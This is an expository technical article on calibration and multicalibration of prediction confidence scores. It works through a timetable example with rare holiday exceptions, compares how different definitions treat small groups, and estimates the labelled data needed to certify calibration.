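# Multicalibration and the trustworthiness of model confidence on rare exceptions

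## Calibration and the cases that an average hides

Many prediction systems attach a probability to what they predict. A weather service gives a 60% chance of rain, hospital software puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 10%, and a language model can give an answer with 90% confidence. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Because calibration is a property of averages, a calibrated predictor can still be badly wrong about a small set of unusual cases. Multicalibration, which computer scientists working on fairness introduced in 2018, is a stricter condition that requires probabilities to match outcomes within each of many chosen groups of cases.

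### Confidence scores and right answers

A confidence score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model or a tool attached to it assigns to an answer being right or an event occurring. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that it writes, and an average of those probabilities over the answer can serve as the score. This is usually a geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because of their length. The user can also ask the model to state a percentage, or an engineer can train a separate, much smaller model to predict from the language model's internal activity whether the answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes such a tool for a model that forecasts events. The tool's scores differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the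 percentages that the forecasting model stated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also count hedging and refusals as confidence signals, since users interpret them.

These numbers can differ a great deal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring the token probabilities. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. So a claim that a model is well calibrated means little unless we know which score it refers to and how the tester obtained it.

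Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct, which is easy for a sum but takes judgement for a free-text reply. By default, Kim and Kang accept an answer if, after some tidying, it matches the reference, contains it or is contained in it. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, take no position on what makes an answer good and use whatever yes-or-no labels human evaluators supply.

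A labelled case is an input paired with what someone has judged to be its true outcome, and that label can be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen popular test sets and found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On most of the fifteen, faulty questions and labels accounted for more than half of what had looked like model failures. The remaining failures were real, and some followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models of January 2025 named the first more than 85% of the time. People had commonly dismissed the last few percent of errors on such tests as noise, but those errors are where a small group of exceptions would appear.

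### Calibration and its usual measure

A score is calibrated if, among the cases given score *p*, a fraction *p* turn out right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the model gives.}$$

The vertical bar can be read as "among the cases with". Real scores miss this target by some amount, and the most common measure of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the cases into bins of similar score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many cases it holds:

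$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|.$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *M* the number of bins, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number of cases in bin *m*, acc<sub>m</sub> the fraction of them that are right and conf<sub>m</sub> their average score. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.9 to its answers to 800 questions and gets 720 of them right, and assigns 0.6 to its answers to another 200 and gets 80 right. The gap is zero in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

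Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ECE can even favour such a model. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets a measured ECE of at least one third, while one who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, a model can also get a deceptively low ECE by reporting very high confidence in every answer.

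### A rule with exceptions

A group is a set of cases picked out by a yes-or-no test on the input, such as "Is this question about mathematics?" or "Does it need high-school knowledge?" A question can belong to both of these groups. The test has to work before anyone knows the outcome, so "the questions the model gets wrong" is not a group. The share of all cases that fall in a group is its group mass.

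Now take a model that follows a rule. The rule is right on 97% of ordinary cases, which make up 99% of the total. On the remaining 1%, the exceptions, it is right only 20% of the time. To fix ideas, the model might answer questions about train times from the weekday timetable, with public holidays as the exceptions. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.9603 + 0.0020 = 0.9623.

Let the model report a confidence of 0.9623 on every case. Then 10,000 cases come out like this:

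| | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,603 | 97% | 96.23% | −0.77 points |
| Exceptions | 100 | 20 | 20% | 96.23% | +76.23 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,623 | 96.23% | 96.23% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every case the same score, and that score equals the fraction of cases it gets right. Yet on the exceptions, the score is 76 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy. Very slight underconfidence on the ordinary cases offsets this in the average, because they outnumber the exceptions 99 to 1. The exceptions still account for 80 of the 377 errors, or about a fifth.

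An average can hide miscalibration in large groups as well as small ones. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe patients to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. Of these patients, 60% have cancer, but they could be a mixture of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. For language models, Detommaso and colleagues imagine scores that are too low on questions about US state capitals and too high on requests for citations in functional analysis, but perfectly calibrated over the two together. Small groups are easier to overlook. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of patients with a particular medical history who are too few to affect the overall error much, and remark that one would not trust the predictor with decisions about them.

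### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more evidence may not help, because most calibration measures use only the score for each case and whether the answer was right, and discard the input. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) calls this prediction-only access.

A different model, whose answer to every case, holiday or not, has the same 96.23% chance of being right, would also report 0.9623 throughout. Its pairs would have the same distribution as the rule's, since the score never varies and 96.23% of the outcomes are "right". No statistical test on the pairs can therefore tell the two models apart, whatever the sample size. Ten thousand pairs are enough to estimate the overall accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points, and a million to within about 0.04, but neither sample gives any information about accuracy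 on holidays. More generally, Gopalan and Hu state that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its pairs of score and outcome look the same as they would if every score were the true probability for its case.

Switching to another measure computed from the same pairs does not solve the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and unlike the ECE it penalises uninformative scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues decompose it into calibration loss, grouping loss (the loss from giving one score to cases with different true chances) and irreducible loss. For the model that always reports 0.9623, the Brier score is about 0.0363. If nothing further distinguishes the cases within each kind, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.0059 and irreducible loss is 0.0304. The pairs alone are enough to compute the total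 and the calibration loss, but not to separate grouping loss from irreducible loss, which is what would reveal the hidden group.

Keeping some information about the input does help. Once the holidays are marked, a modest number of labelled exceptions will show that the model is right on about one in five of them. But the measurement has to use the marks properly. Computing the gap for each group and then averaging the gaps, weighted by group size as the ECE weights its bins, gives 0.99 × 0.0077 + 0.01 × 0.7623, or about 0.015. That is a third of the error of the forecasting tool described above, and it looks excellent because the 76-point gap on holidays is multiplied by one hundredth.

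The pairs would reveal the exceptions if the model gave them noticeably lower or higher scores than the rest, because they would then fall into bins of their own and any miscalibration there would show. Exceptions stay hidden only to the extent that they share their scores with ordinary cases, which does happen in practice. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) uses the term "silent overconfidence" for models whose accuracy drops on unfamiliar subtypes while their confidence barely changes. The rule is an extreme case, with a drop of 77 points in accuracy and none in confidence.

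An older experiment with images comes remarkably close to the invented numbers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of these, or 0.85%, showed blond men. On new photographs the network was right 94.8% of the time overall and 41.1% of the time on its worst group. On the training photographs its accuracy for the worst group had been 99.9%, so a check on the training data would have found nothing. (The researchers used the true hair colour to draw up the groups, which a user of the network would not have, so these are not quite groups in the sense above.)

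In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) then asked whether confidence could at least be used to filter out mistakes. They let a classifier abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold on the same collection of photographs, average accuracy rose but accuracy on the worst group fell. Within that group, predictions made with higher confidence were more likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence cases would have missed the predictions most prone to error.

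### Three reasons for failure on a small group

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error on a group into variance, bias and noise, which correspond to three different reasons a model could do so badly on the exceptions.

The model may have seen too few examples. If the training data contain only a handful of holiday timetables, what the model learns about holidays depends on which ones happened to be included. This is variance, and the remedy is more training cases from the group. Chen and colleagues found that the error on a group tends to fall with the number *n* of its training examples roughly as α*n*<sup>−β</sup> + δ, where α and β are positive constants and δ is a floor. More examples are worth collecting while the curve is still falling, but once it has flattened out well above zero, the remaining error is no longer due to a shortage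 of examples.

A model may go wrong by relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in most of the training data but isn't what makes it right. For example, the rule "It is Monday, so the Monday timetable applies" fails when a holiday falls on a Monday. In a medical example from Jones and colleagues, a model reading X-rays for fluid around the lungs can learn to look for the chest tube that doctors commonly use to treat it. The model then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models similarly exploit associations between a question's syntax and its subject area, though the experiments did not cover reasoning models.

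Ordinary training encourages this. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model that does best on average over the available data, and a shortcut that works 99 times in 100 does very well on average. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied when a network large enough to fit every training example still takes the shortcut. In the paper's simulations, large models did so when the shortcut fitted a large share of the data and gave a clear signal relative to the feature that really determines the answer. They memorised the exceptions one by one, which does not help with new exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight in training did not fix this, but discarding most of the ordinary cases worked much better. So a shortcut can survive a lot of extra data if the new data have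 the same lopsided mix as the old.

The outcome may also be irreducibly uncertain given the model's inputs. For example, the railway may decide its holiday service on the morning of the holiday, and nothing in the question indicates what it will decide. Chen and colleagues point out that reducing this uncertainty requires a new variable, such as a feed from the railway's control room, so more training on the same inputs would not help. Arithmetic can sometimes rule this explanation out. If the question has only two possible answers, uncertainty alone cannot explain an accuracy of 20% on the exceptions, because a model that recognised them and gave the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time.

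Why the model gets the exceptions wrong matters much less for correcting its confidence than for correcting its answers. As long as the model keeps answering as it does and no other information distinguishes one exception from another, the calibrated confidence on an exception is 0.20, whether the cause is scarcity, a shortcut or chance. The confidence can therefore be corrected for a group even when nobody yet knows how to improve the answers, and a person who sees 0.20 instead of 0.96 knows to check the timetable. But someone first has to know that the group exists, be able to recognise its members and have enough labelled cases from it.

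## What multicalibration promises a small group

Once someone can recognise the exceptions, it makes sense to require calibration on them separately, as multicalibration does for a collection of groups. How much this helps a group covering 1% of cases depends on how the definition measures error. Under the most common measure, the confidence on such a group can be wrong by almost any amount.

### Groups that a simple test can find

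*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) begins with a concern about lending. Suppose people in some community repay mortgages less often than average, and a lender's algorithm gives every member the community's average repayment rate. The scores are calibrated for the community, but members who would almost certainly repay get the same low score as everyone else in it, and the lender turns them down.

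Calibration on every possible subset of people would require the exact probability for each person, because a single person is also a subset. A small sample of outcomes cannot supply these probabilities.

The guarantee therefore has to exclude some subsets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then points to a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked them, or they may just have been lucky. Anyone can find such a set afterwards by collecting the people who repaid. The paper therefore holds the algorithm responsible for every set that a limited kind of computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, could have picked out from the data beforehand. These sets make up the group class, which can be very large, and they need not correspond to characteristics such as race or sex.

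For the timetable model in the running example, any sensible class includes the simple test "Is the travel date a public holiday?" but not a set of 100 unrelated questions that the model happened to get wrong, because the only way to describe that set is to list every question.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Write *f*(*X*) for the score on an input *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if not. For a group *g*, let *g*(*X*) be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let 𝒢 be the group class. Multiaccuracy requires the average score to equal the average outcome in every group:

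$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid g(X)=1\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over cases. Multicalibration requires the same at each score level within the group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid g(X)=1,\ f(X)=v\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every score } v \text{ that occurs in the group.}$$

The model that always reports 0.9623 fails both conditions on holidays, when it is right 20% of the time. Reporting 0.20 on holidays and 0.97 on ordinary days satisfies both.

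To see how the conditions differ, suppose 20 of the 100 holiday questions, chosen at random, get a score of 1 and the other 80 get a score of 0. The average score is 0.20, which matches the share of answers that are right, so the scores are multiaccurate on the holidays. But only about 4 of the 20 answers with a score of 1 are right, and so are about 16 of the 80 with a score of 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar example, in which everyone in a group has a 50% chance and the predictor gives half of them 1 and half of them 0. They call this arguably discriminatory because it divides people who do not differ.

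If every member of a group gets the same score, multiaccuracy and multicalibration are equivalent on that group because there is only one score level to check. When the scores vary, they can satisfy multiaccuracy without satisfying multicalibration. In the hair-colour experiment of Jones and colleagues, higher confidence within the worst group went with more mistakes. Lowering all the scores in that group until their average was right would achieve multiaccuracy, but higher scores would still go with more mistakes. Anyone who sends low-scoring cases to a human reviewer needs the scores to be right at each level.

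No real score satisfies these conditions exactly, so researchers measure how far it misses. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses what is now a standard measure:

$$\mathrm{MC}(f) = \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \sum_{v} \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\,\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For each group and score level, the formula adds up score minus outcome over the group members with that score, then divides by the total number of cases, including those outside the group. It then sums the absolute values of these errors over the score levels for each group and takes the largest sum.

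This formula picks one group and keeps it for all score levels. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define a stricter version, swap multicalibration, in which an auditor can pick a different group at each level:

$$\sum_{v} \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\,\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

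Suppose there are ten groups and ten score levels, and each group has an error of 0.005 at just one level, which is different for each group. The standard error is then 0.005 and the swap error is 0.05. A small swap error guarantees a small standard error, and when either is exactly zero, so is the other. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the known algorithms already achieve the stricter swap version, because they search each score level separately.

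### What a tolerance means for 1% of the cases

The formula divides by the number of all cases rather than by the size of the group, and for a small group this makes an enormous difference. Each term is a product of three factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(v-Y)\bigr] = \Pr(g=1)\cdot\Pr(f=v \mid g=1)\cdot\bigl(v-\Pr(Y=1\mid f=v,\,g=1)\bigr).$$

The factor Pr(*g* = 1) is the group mass. Taking the absolute value of the rest and summing over score levels gives the ECE that one would compute from the group's members alone, which is the within-group error. So the quantity that the theorems bound is a mass-weighted error,

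mass-weighted error = group mass × within-group error,

and a tolerance of ε for it guarantees only that

within-group error ≤ ε / group mass.

For the holidays, the within-group error is 0.7623 and the mass is 0.01, so the mass-weighted error is 0.0076. The mass-weighted error is the same for the ordinary days and 0 over all cases. So with a tolerance of 0.01, the timetable model already counts as multicalibrated on a class that includes the holidays, without any correction.

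Even a model that reported a confidence of 1 on every holiday and was never right would still pass, because its mass-weighted error there would be 0.01. No score can be off by more than 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees nothing about a group of mass 0.01. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses this fact in a calculation, where the error of a group with mass below γ is "trivially at most γ". Guaranteeing a within-group error of at most 0.05 on the holidays would require a tolerance of 0.0005, and a smaller tolerance requires more labelled cases.

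Changing the way a definition treats the scores doesn't get round this. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a general form that covers many of the variants in the literature. It bounds the average of

$$c(X)\cdot w(f(X))\cdot(Y-f(X)),$$

where *c* marks the group and *w* is any of a chosen set of functions of the score with values between −1 and 1. If *w* can be any such function and the only group is the whole population, the result is the ordinary ECE. If it picks out intervals of scores, the result is a binned version. But *w* and *Y* − *f*(*X*) are never larger than 1 in size, so the average can't exceed the group's mass, whichever *w* one chooses.

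Squaring the errors makes the bound even looser. Detommaso and colleagues define a score as α-multicalibrated if the average squared calibration gap within each group is below α divided by the group mass. With α = 0.01 and a mass of 0.01, the limit is 1, the largest value a squared gap can take, so again there is no guarantee. (The squared gap for the holidays is 0.7623², or about 0.58.) For a group with a mass of 0.10, the limit is 0.10, which allows a gap of about 32 percentage points on every member. The unsquared definition allows only 10 with the same tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 can give very different guarantees in different papers.

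Weighting errors by mass is reasonable if a wrong confidence does the same harm wherever it occurs, since 100 badly scored questions in 10,000 then add little to the total harm. It also lets a theorem cover every group in the class without a lower limit on size. The tolerance is a ceiling, so the error of the corrected scores on a small group may be much smaller than the theorem allows. But one has to measure the error within the group to know, and a passenger who asks about a holiday train faces the full 76-point error.

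### Three conventions for small groups

In their 2017 definition, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the error among the group members who receive a given score, without mass weighting, so the same bound α applies to small and large groups. But every group in the class must have a mass of at least γ, and the bound can ignore up to a fraction α of each group's members, since some score levels will have too few members to check. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the holidays are just large enough to qualify, and a constant score of 0.9623 violates the bound by a wide margin.

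They chose this measure deliberately, because if the definition measured the error at each score level relative to the whole population, a predictor could pass every check by using many different scores, each for very few people. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the tolerance is 0.01 and the predictor assigns 100 different scores at random. No group then has more than about 1% of all cases at any one level, so every check passes even though the scores are meaningless. Summing the errors over all levels, as the standard formula does, detects this in large groups. For example, if half of all outcomes are positive, random scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a total error of about 0.25. The sum doesn't help in a small group, because it can't exceed the group's share of all cases.

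A third convention, between a fixed within-group bound and full mass weighting, scales the tolerance with the group's sampling noise. Among *n* labelled cases, a group of mass *m* has about *nm* members. If their scores all equal *p* and *p* is correct, the fraction of right answers among them will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*nm*). Multiplying by *m* gives the noise in the mass-weighted error, √(*m p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This noise shrinks with the square root of the mass, while mass weighting allows for an error that shrinks with the mass. A tolerance proportional to √*m* therefore roughly matches the precision with which the data can measure each group's error.

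Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) proved in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* that such a guarantee is achievable. For a group of mass *m*, their algorithm keeps the mass-weighted error at each score level below ε√*m*, but it needs about 1/ε times as many labelled cases. Dividing by *m* gives a bound of ε/√*m* on the error within the group. For ε = 0.01 and a group of mass 0.01, that bound is 0.10 per score level, compared with 1 from mass weighting alone.

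Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, which describes a correction method that Meta runs on hundreds of its models, use the noise itself. They divide a group's mass-weighted error by

$$\tau_g = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,g(X)\,f(X)\,(1-f(X))\,\bigr]}.$$

In the timetable example, τ is about 0.019 for the holidays and 0.19 for the ordinary days. Both groups have a mass-weighted error of 0.0076, but dividing by τ gives 0.40 for the holidays and 0.04 for the ordinary days. With 10,000 labelled cases, these ratios correspond to 40 and 4 standard deviations. This measure also gives especially heavy weight to confident mistakes, because *f*(1 − *f*) is small when the score is close to 1.

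The table gives the within-group error that each convention allows for a tolerance of 0.01. A dash means that the convention promises nothing.

| Group mass | Within-group bound, minimum mass 1% | Mass-weighted | Mass-weighted, squared | Square root of mass | Sampling noise, all scores 0.9623 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
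| 1% | 0.01 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 0.1% | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.060 |

The within-group bound excludes up to 1% of each group's members, and the square-root bound applies at each score level. The squared column shows the largest uniform gap. A tolerance of 0.01 takes far more data under some conventions than others, so the important comparison is how quickly each guarantee weakens down its column.

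The within-group bound with a minimum mass is the best choice for a rare group that someone has already identified. An error of 0.05 means the same to a passenger on a holiday as on any other day, and the minimum mass makes clear which groups the guarantee doesn't cover. The minimum must be below the mass of the smallest group that matters, so for the holidays it can be no higher than 1%.

Measuring calibration error relative to sampling noise is better for comparing many groups of very different sizes, because it flags a small group as soon as the data justify it. But this ratio measures the evidence for an error rather than its size. Tax and colleagues give the example of two predictors with the same calibration error of 0.05, which is 20 times the noise for one and twice the noise for the other. Suppose a model reports 0.70 on a small group and is right 60% of the time. With 10 labelled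 members, the gap is about 0.7 times the noise, which is consistent with chance. With 1,000, it is about 7 times the noise. Users in the group face the same 10-point gap in both cases, so the ratio needs converting back into percentage points before anyone acts on it.

### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

Dwork and colleagues arrive at the same definitions from a different direction. Take the scores at face value and use them to simulate outcomes: where the score is 0.9, record "right" with a probability of 90%. If the scores were the true probabilities, the simulated records would look just like real ones. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a collection of tests if every test *A* in the collection accepts real and simulated records almost equally often:

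$$\bigl|\Pr[A(X,Y)=1]-\Pr[A(X,\tilde{Y})=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon,$$

where *Ỹ* is the simulated outcome. Gopalan and Hu's description of calibration, in which pairs of score and outcome look as they would if every score were true, is the case where the test sees only the score and the outcome. Here it can also see the input.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board sees patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes. The program is multiaccurate if the board can't tell the two apart without seeing the program's scores, and multicalibrated if it still can't when it sees them. At two stricter levels, the board can also run the program on other patients or read its code. For the first two levels, a predictor need not be much more complex than the tests it has to pass. For the stricter two, Dwork and colleagues prove,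 under plausible assumptions about computational hardness, that its complexity can't be bounded by any polynomial in the complexity of the tests and 1/ε.

The equivalence has the same problem with small groups. Consider a test that accepts a record if the date is a holiday and the answer is right. It accepts 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0020 of the real records and 0.01 × 0.9623 = 0.0096 of the simulated ones. The difference, 0.0076, is again the mass-weighted error, and it is within a tolerance of 0.01. Dwork and colleagues compensate in their theorems by shrinking the tolerance. A tolerance of ε = αγ is enough to guarantee multiaccuracy with a within-group error of at most α on all groups of mass at least γ. For multicalibration with scores rounded to *k* levels, ε = α²γ/*k* is enough. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and 20 levels, these tolerances are 0.0005 and 0.00000125.

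### What exact multicalibration leaves open

Even if a score is exactly multicalibrated, with no calibration error on any group in the class, however small, the answers may be bad, as the timetable model's are on holidays. The scores may not be very informative either. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that, depending on the group class, a multicalibrated predictor can be much coarser than the true probabilities.

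The correction tends not to make the scores worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any predictor α-multicalibrated while raising its average squared distance from the true probabilities by less than 6α, and that large changes to the scores are improvements. In the timetable example, replacing 0.9623 with 0.97 and 0.20 removes all of the grouping loss from the Brier score. However, multicalibration fits the scores to the recorded outcomes, even if those labels are wrong or reflect past unfairness.

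An exact guarantee also doesn't determine the chance that a single answer is right. Among holiday questions with a score of 0.20, one answer in five is right. Each answer might have a 20% chance, or the model might always be right about one line that runs its normal service and always wrong about the rest. Dwork and colleagues argue that outcomes alone cannot distinguish such possibilities because, for example, each patient either survives five years or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the trial. They consider a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient computation can distinguish the two groups. The best anyone can do is predict one half for everybody, although this is wrong for every individual.

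The guarantee does not extend to groups outside the class, even when they are combinations of groups inside it. Suppose half of all questions are about the coast line and, independently, half are about evening trains. The model is always right about evening trains on the coast and daytime trains inland, and always wrong about the others. A score of 0.5 on every question is exactly calibrated overall, on the coast line, and on evening trains. But it is 50 percentage points too high on daytime coast trains, which make up a quarter of all questions. To rule this out, the class has to include the combination as a group.

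Sometimes no class of tests is rich enough, because the input lacks the necessary information. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention lenders whose data are too limited to identify the qualified members of a community. Similarly, if passengers give the timetable model only a station and a weekday, and holidays are spread evenly over both, no test on the input can pick out the holidays. A constant score of 0.9623 is then exactly multicalibrated for every class of tests on that input.

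## How many labelled cases the promise needs

Measuring how often a model is right on one named group takes a few hundred labelled members of that group. The general theorems can require billions of random cases to give a guarantee for every group in a rich class. Most of the difference comes from the theorems having to hold even in the worst situations, and some comes from labelling cases at random instead of looking for the rare ones.

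### One named group

Suppose the railway wants to check the timetable model's scores on public holidays. The average score depends only on the questions, so computing it takes no labels. The accuracy does need them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the accuracy on *n* independent labelled holidays is likely to be from the true accuracy:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\text{measured}-\text{true}|\ge t\bigr)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

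For a margin of *t* = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2}=\frac{3.689}{0.005}\approx 738.$$

If 1% of questions concern holidays, 738 of them turn up in about 73,800 random questions. (The number of holidays in a sample also varies, so being 95% sure of getting 738 takes about 78,400.)

With that many labels, a measured gap of more than 5 points between score and accuracy is good evidence of a bias. But a true bias of 5 points could produce a measured gap of anything from 0 to 10. Reliably distinguishing that bias from no bias requires a margin of 2.5 points, which takes four times as many holidays, or about 2,950.

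Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the accuracy, so it has to allow for the value at which outcomes vary most, 50%. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance *p*(1 − *p*) into account and requires

$$n=\ln(2/0.05)\cdot\frac{2p(1-p)+2t/3}{t^2}.$$

For the same margin, this comes to 136 cases when the accuracy *p* is 0.97, 522 when it is 0.20, and 787 when it is 0.50. The last figure is slightly more than Hoeffding requires. So the big reduction is on ordinary days, when the model does well and labels are plentiful anyway.

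Certifying that an error is small takes hundreds of labels, but finding a large error takes far fewer. The timetable model's scores are 76 percentage points too high on holidays, and five labelled holidays are enough to detect this. The test flags the model if at least two of the five answers are wrong. It would wrongly flag a model that was right 96.23% of the time with a probability of 1.3%, and it would miss the actual model, which is right 20% of the time, with a probability of 0.7%.

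### Many groups and several score levels

Testing more groups gives chance more opportunities to mislead. With a million tests at 95% confidence each, some 50,000 could go wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, one divides the permitted 5% by a million:

$$n=\frac{\ln(2\times 10^6/0.05)}{0.005}=\frac{17.504}{0.005}\approx 3{,}501.$$

A million groups need less than five times as many labelled members per group as one group does, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The total doesn't grow a millionfold either, since each random question counts towards every group it belongs to. If each group contains at least 1% of questions, about 350,000 random questions are enough for all of them. These figures hold only if somebody fixes the list of groups before looking at the labels. A person who looks first and then picks a suspicious group has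 to count every group they might have picked.

No method can avoid the logarithm in general. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which a classifier must do nearly as well on every group as the better of two constant answers.

Multicalibration also requires the scores to be right at each level, which can take more labelled cases than adding groups does. Suppose the scores take ten values and the holidays are spread evenly over them. Estimating the accuracy at every level to within 5 points takes 1,199 labelled holidays per level, or 11,990 in all. The within-group error, which averages the gaps over the levels, needs only 1,986. A sum of ten absolute gaps equals the largest of the 2¹⁰ sums formed by giving each gap a plus or minus sign, so estimating it is like running 1,024 tests on the same cases.

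| Labelled members per group | Average accuracy | Average gap over ten levels | Each of ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 738 | 1,986 | 11,990 |
| A million groups | 3,501 | 4,749 | 39,620 |

For groups that make up 1% of the population, the number of random cases needed is 100 times the number of group members needed. In the middle column, each extra score level adds about 139 members, regardless of the number of groups. Finer scores therefore need more data, and in the general theory the amount needed depends on how fine the scores have to be.

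### Why the general rate is a cube

The calculations so far concern fixed scores, but a multicalibration algorithm has to choose scores that suit every group at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that, in the worst case, about ε⁻³ labelled cases are necessary and sufficient for a mass-weighted tolerance of ε, provided that the number of groups may grow with 1/ε. Halving the tolerance therefore requires about eight times as many cases. The rate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it is a poor guide to the actual number needed.

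Plain calibration takes about ε⁻² cases, because a model can estimate its overall accuracy and report that number every time. The rate is also ε⁻² for a fixed list of groups, because overlapping groups divide the cases into cells, such as "evening trains on the coast on a holiday", and measuring the accuracy in each cell is enough. But |𝒢| groups can produce 2<sup>|𝒢|</sup> cells: 1,024 for ten groups and about a trillion for forty. At ε = 0.01, measuring every cell already takes more than ε⁻³ cases with seven groups.

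The cube comes from a trade-off in the number of score levels. Rounding scores to *K* levels introduces an error of about 1/*K*, and estimating the gaps at those levels from *n* cases adds about √(*K*/*n*). The two errors balance at about *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> when *K* is about *n*<sup>1/3</sup>. The algorithm that achieves this goes through the labelled cases one at a time and revises its scoring rule after each. It then scores every new case with one of these rules, drawn at random.

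Coarser scores would need fewer levels and less data. The lower bound comes from an example in which the groups rule out coarse scores.

The proof uses *m* equally common kinds of question, with *m* roughly 1/ε. The chance of a right answer rises slightly across the kinds, like a staircase. The odd-numbered steps have known heights, but each even-numbered step may be either level with the one before it or higher by an amount *h*. If all the chances lie between 1/4 and 3/4, *h* is 1/(16*m*). With *m* = 1,024, there are 512 unknown yes-or-no choices, each of which changes a probability by about 0.00006. The proof keeps only a set of staircases, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of these choices, and the number of staircases in the set is still exponential in *m*.

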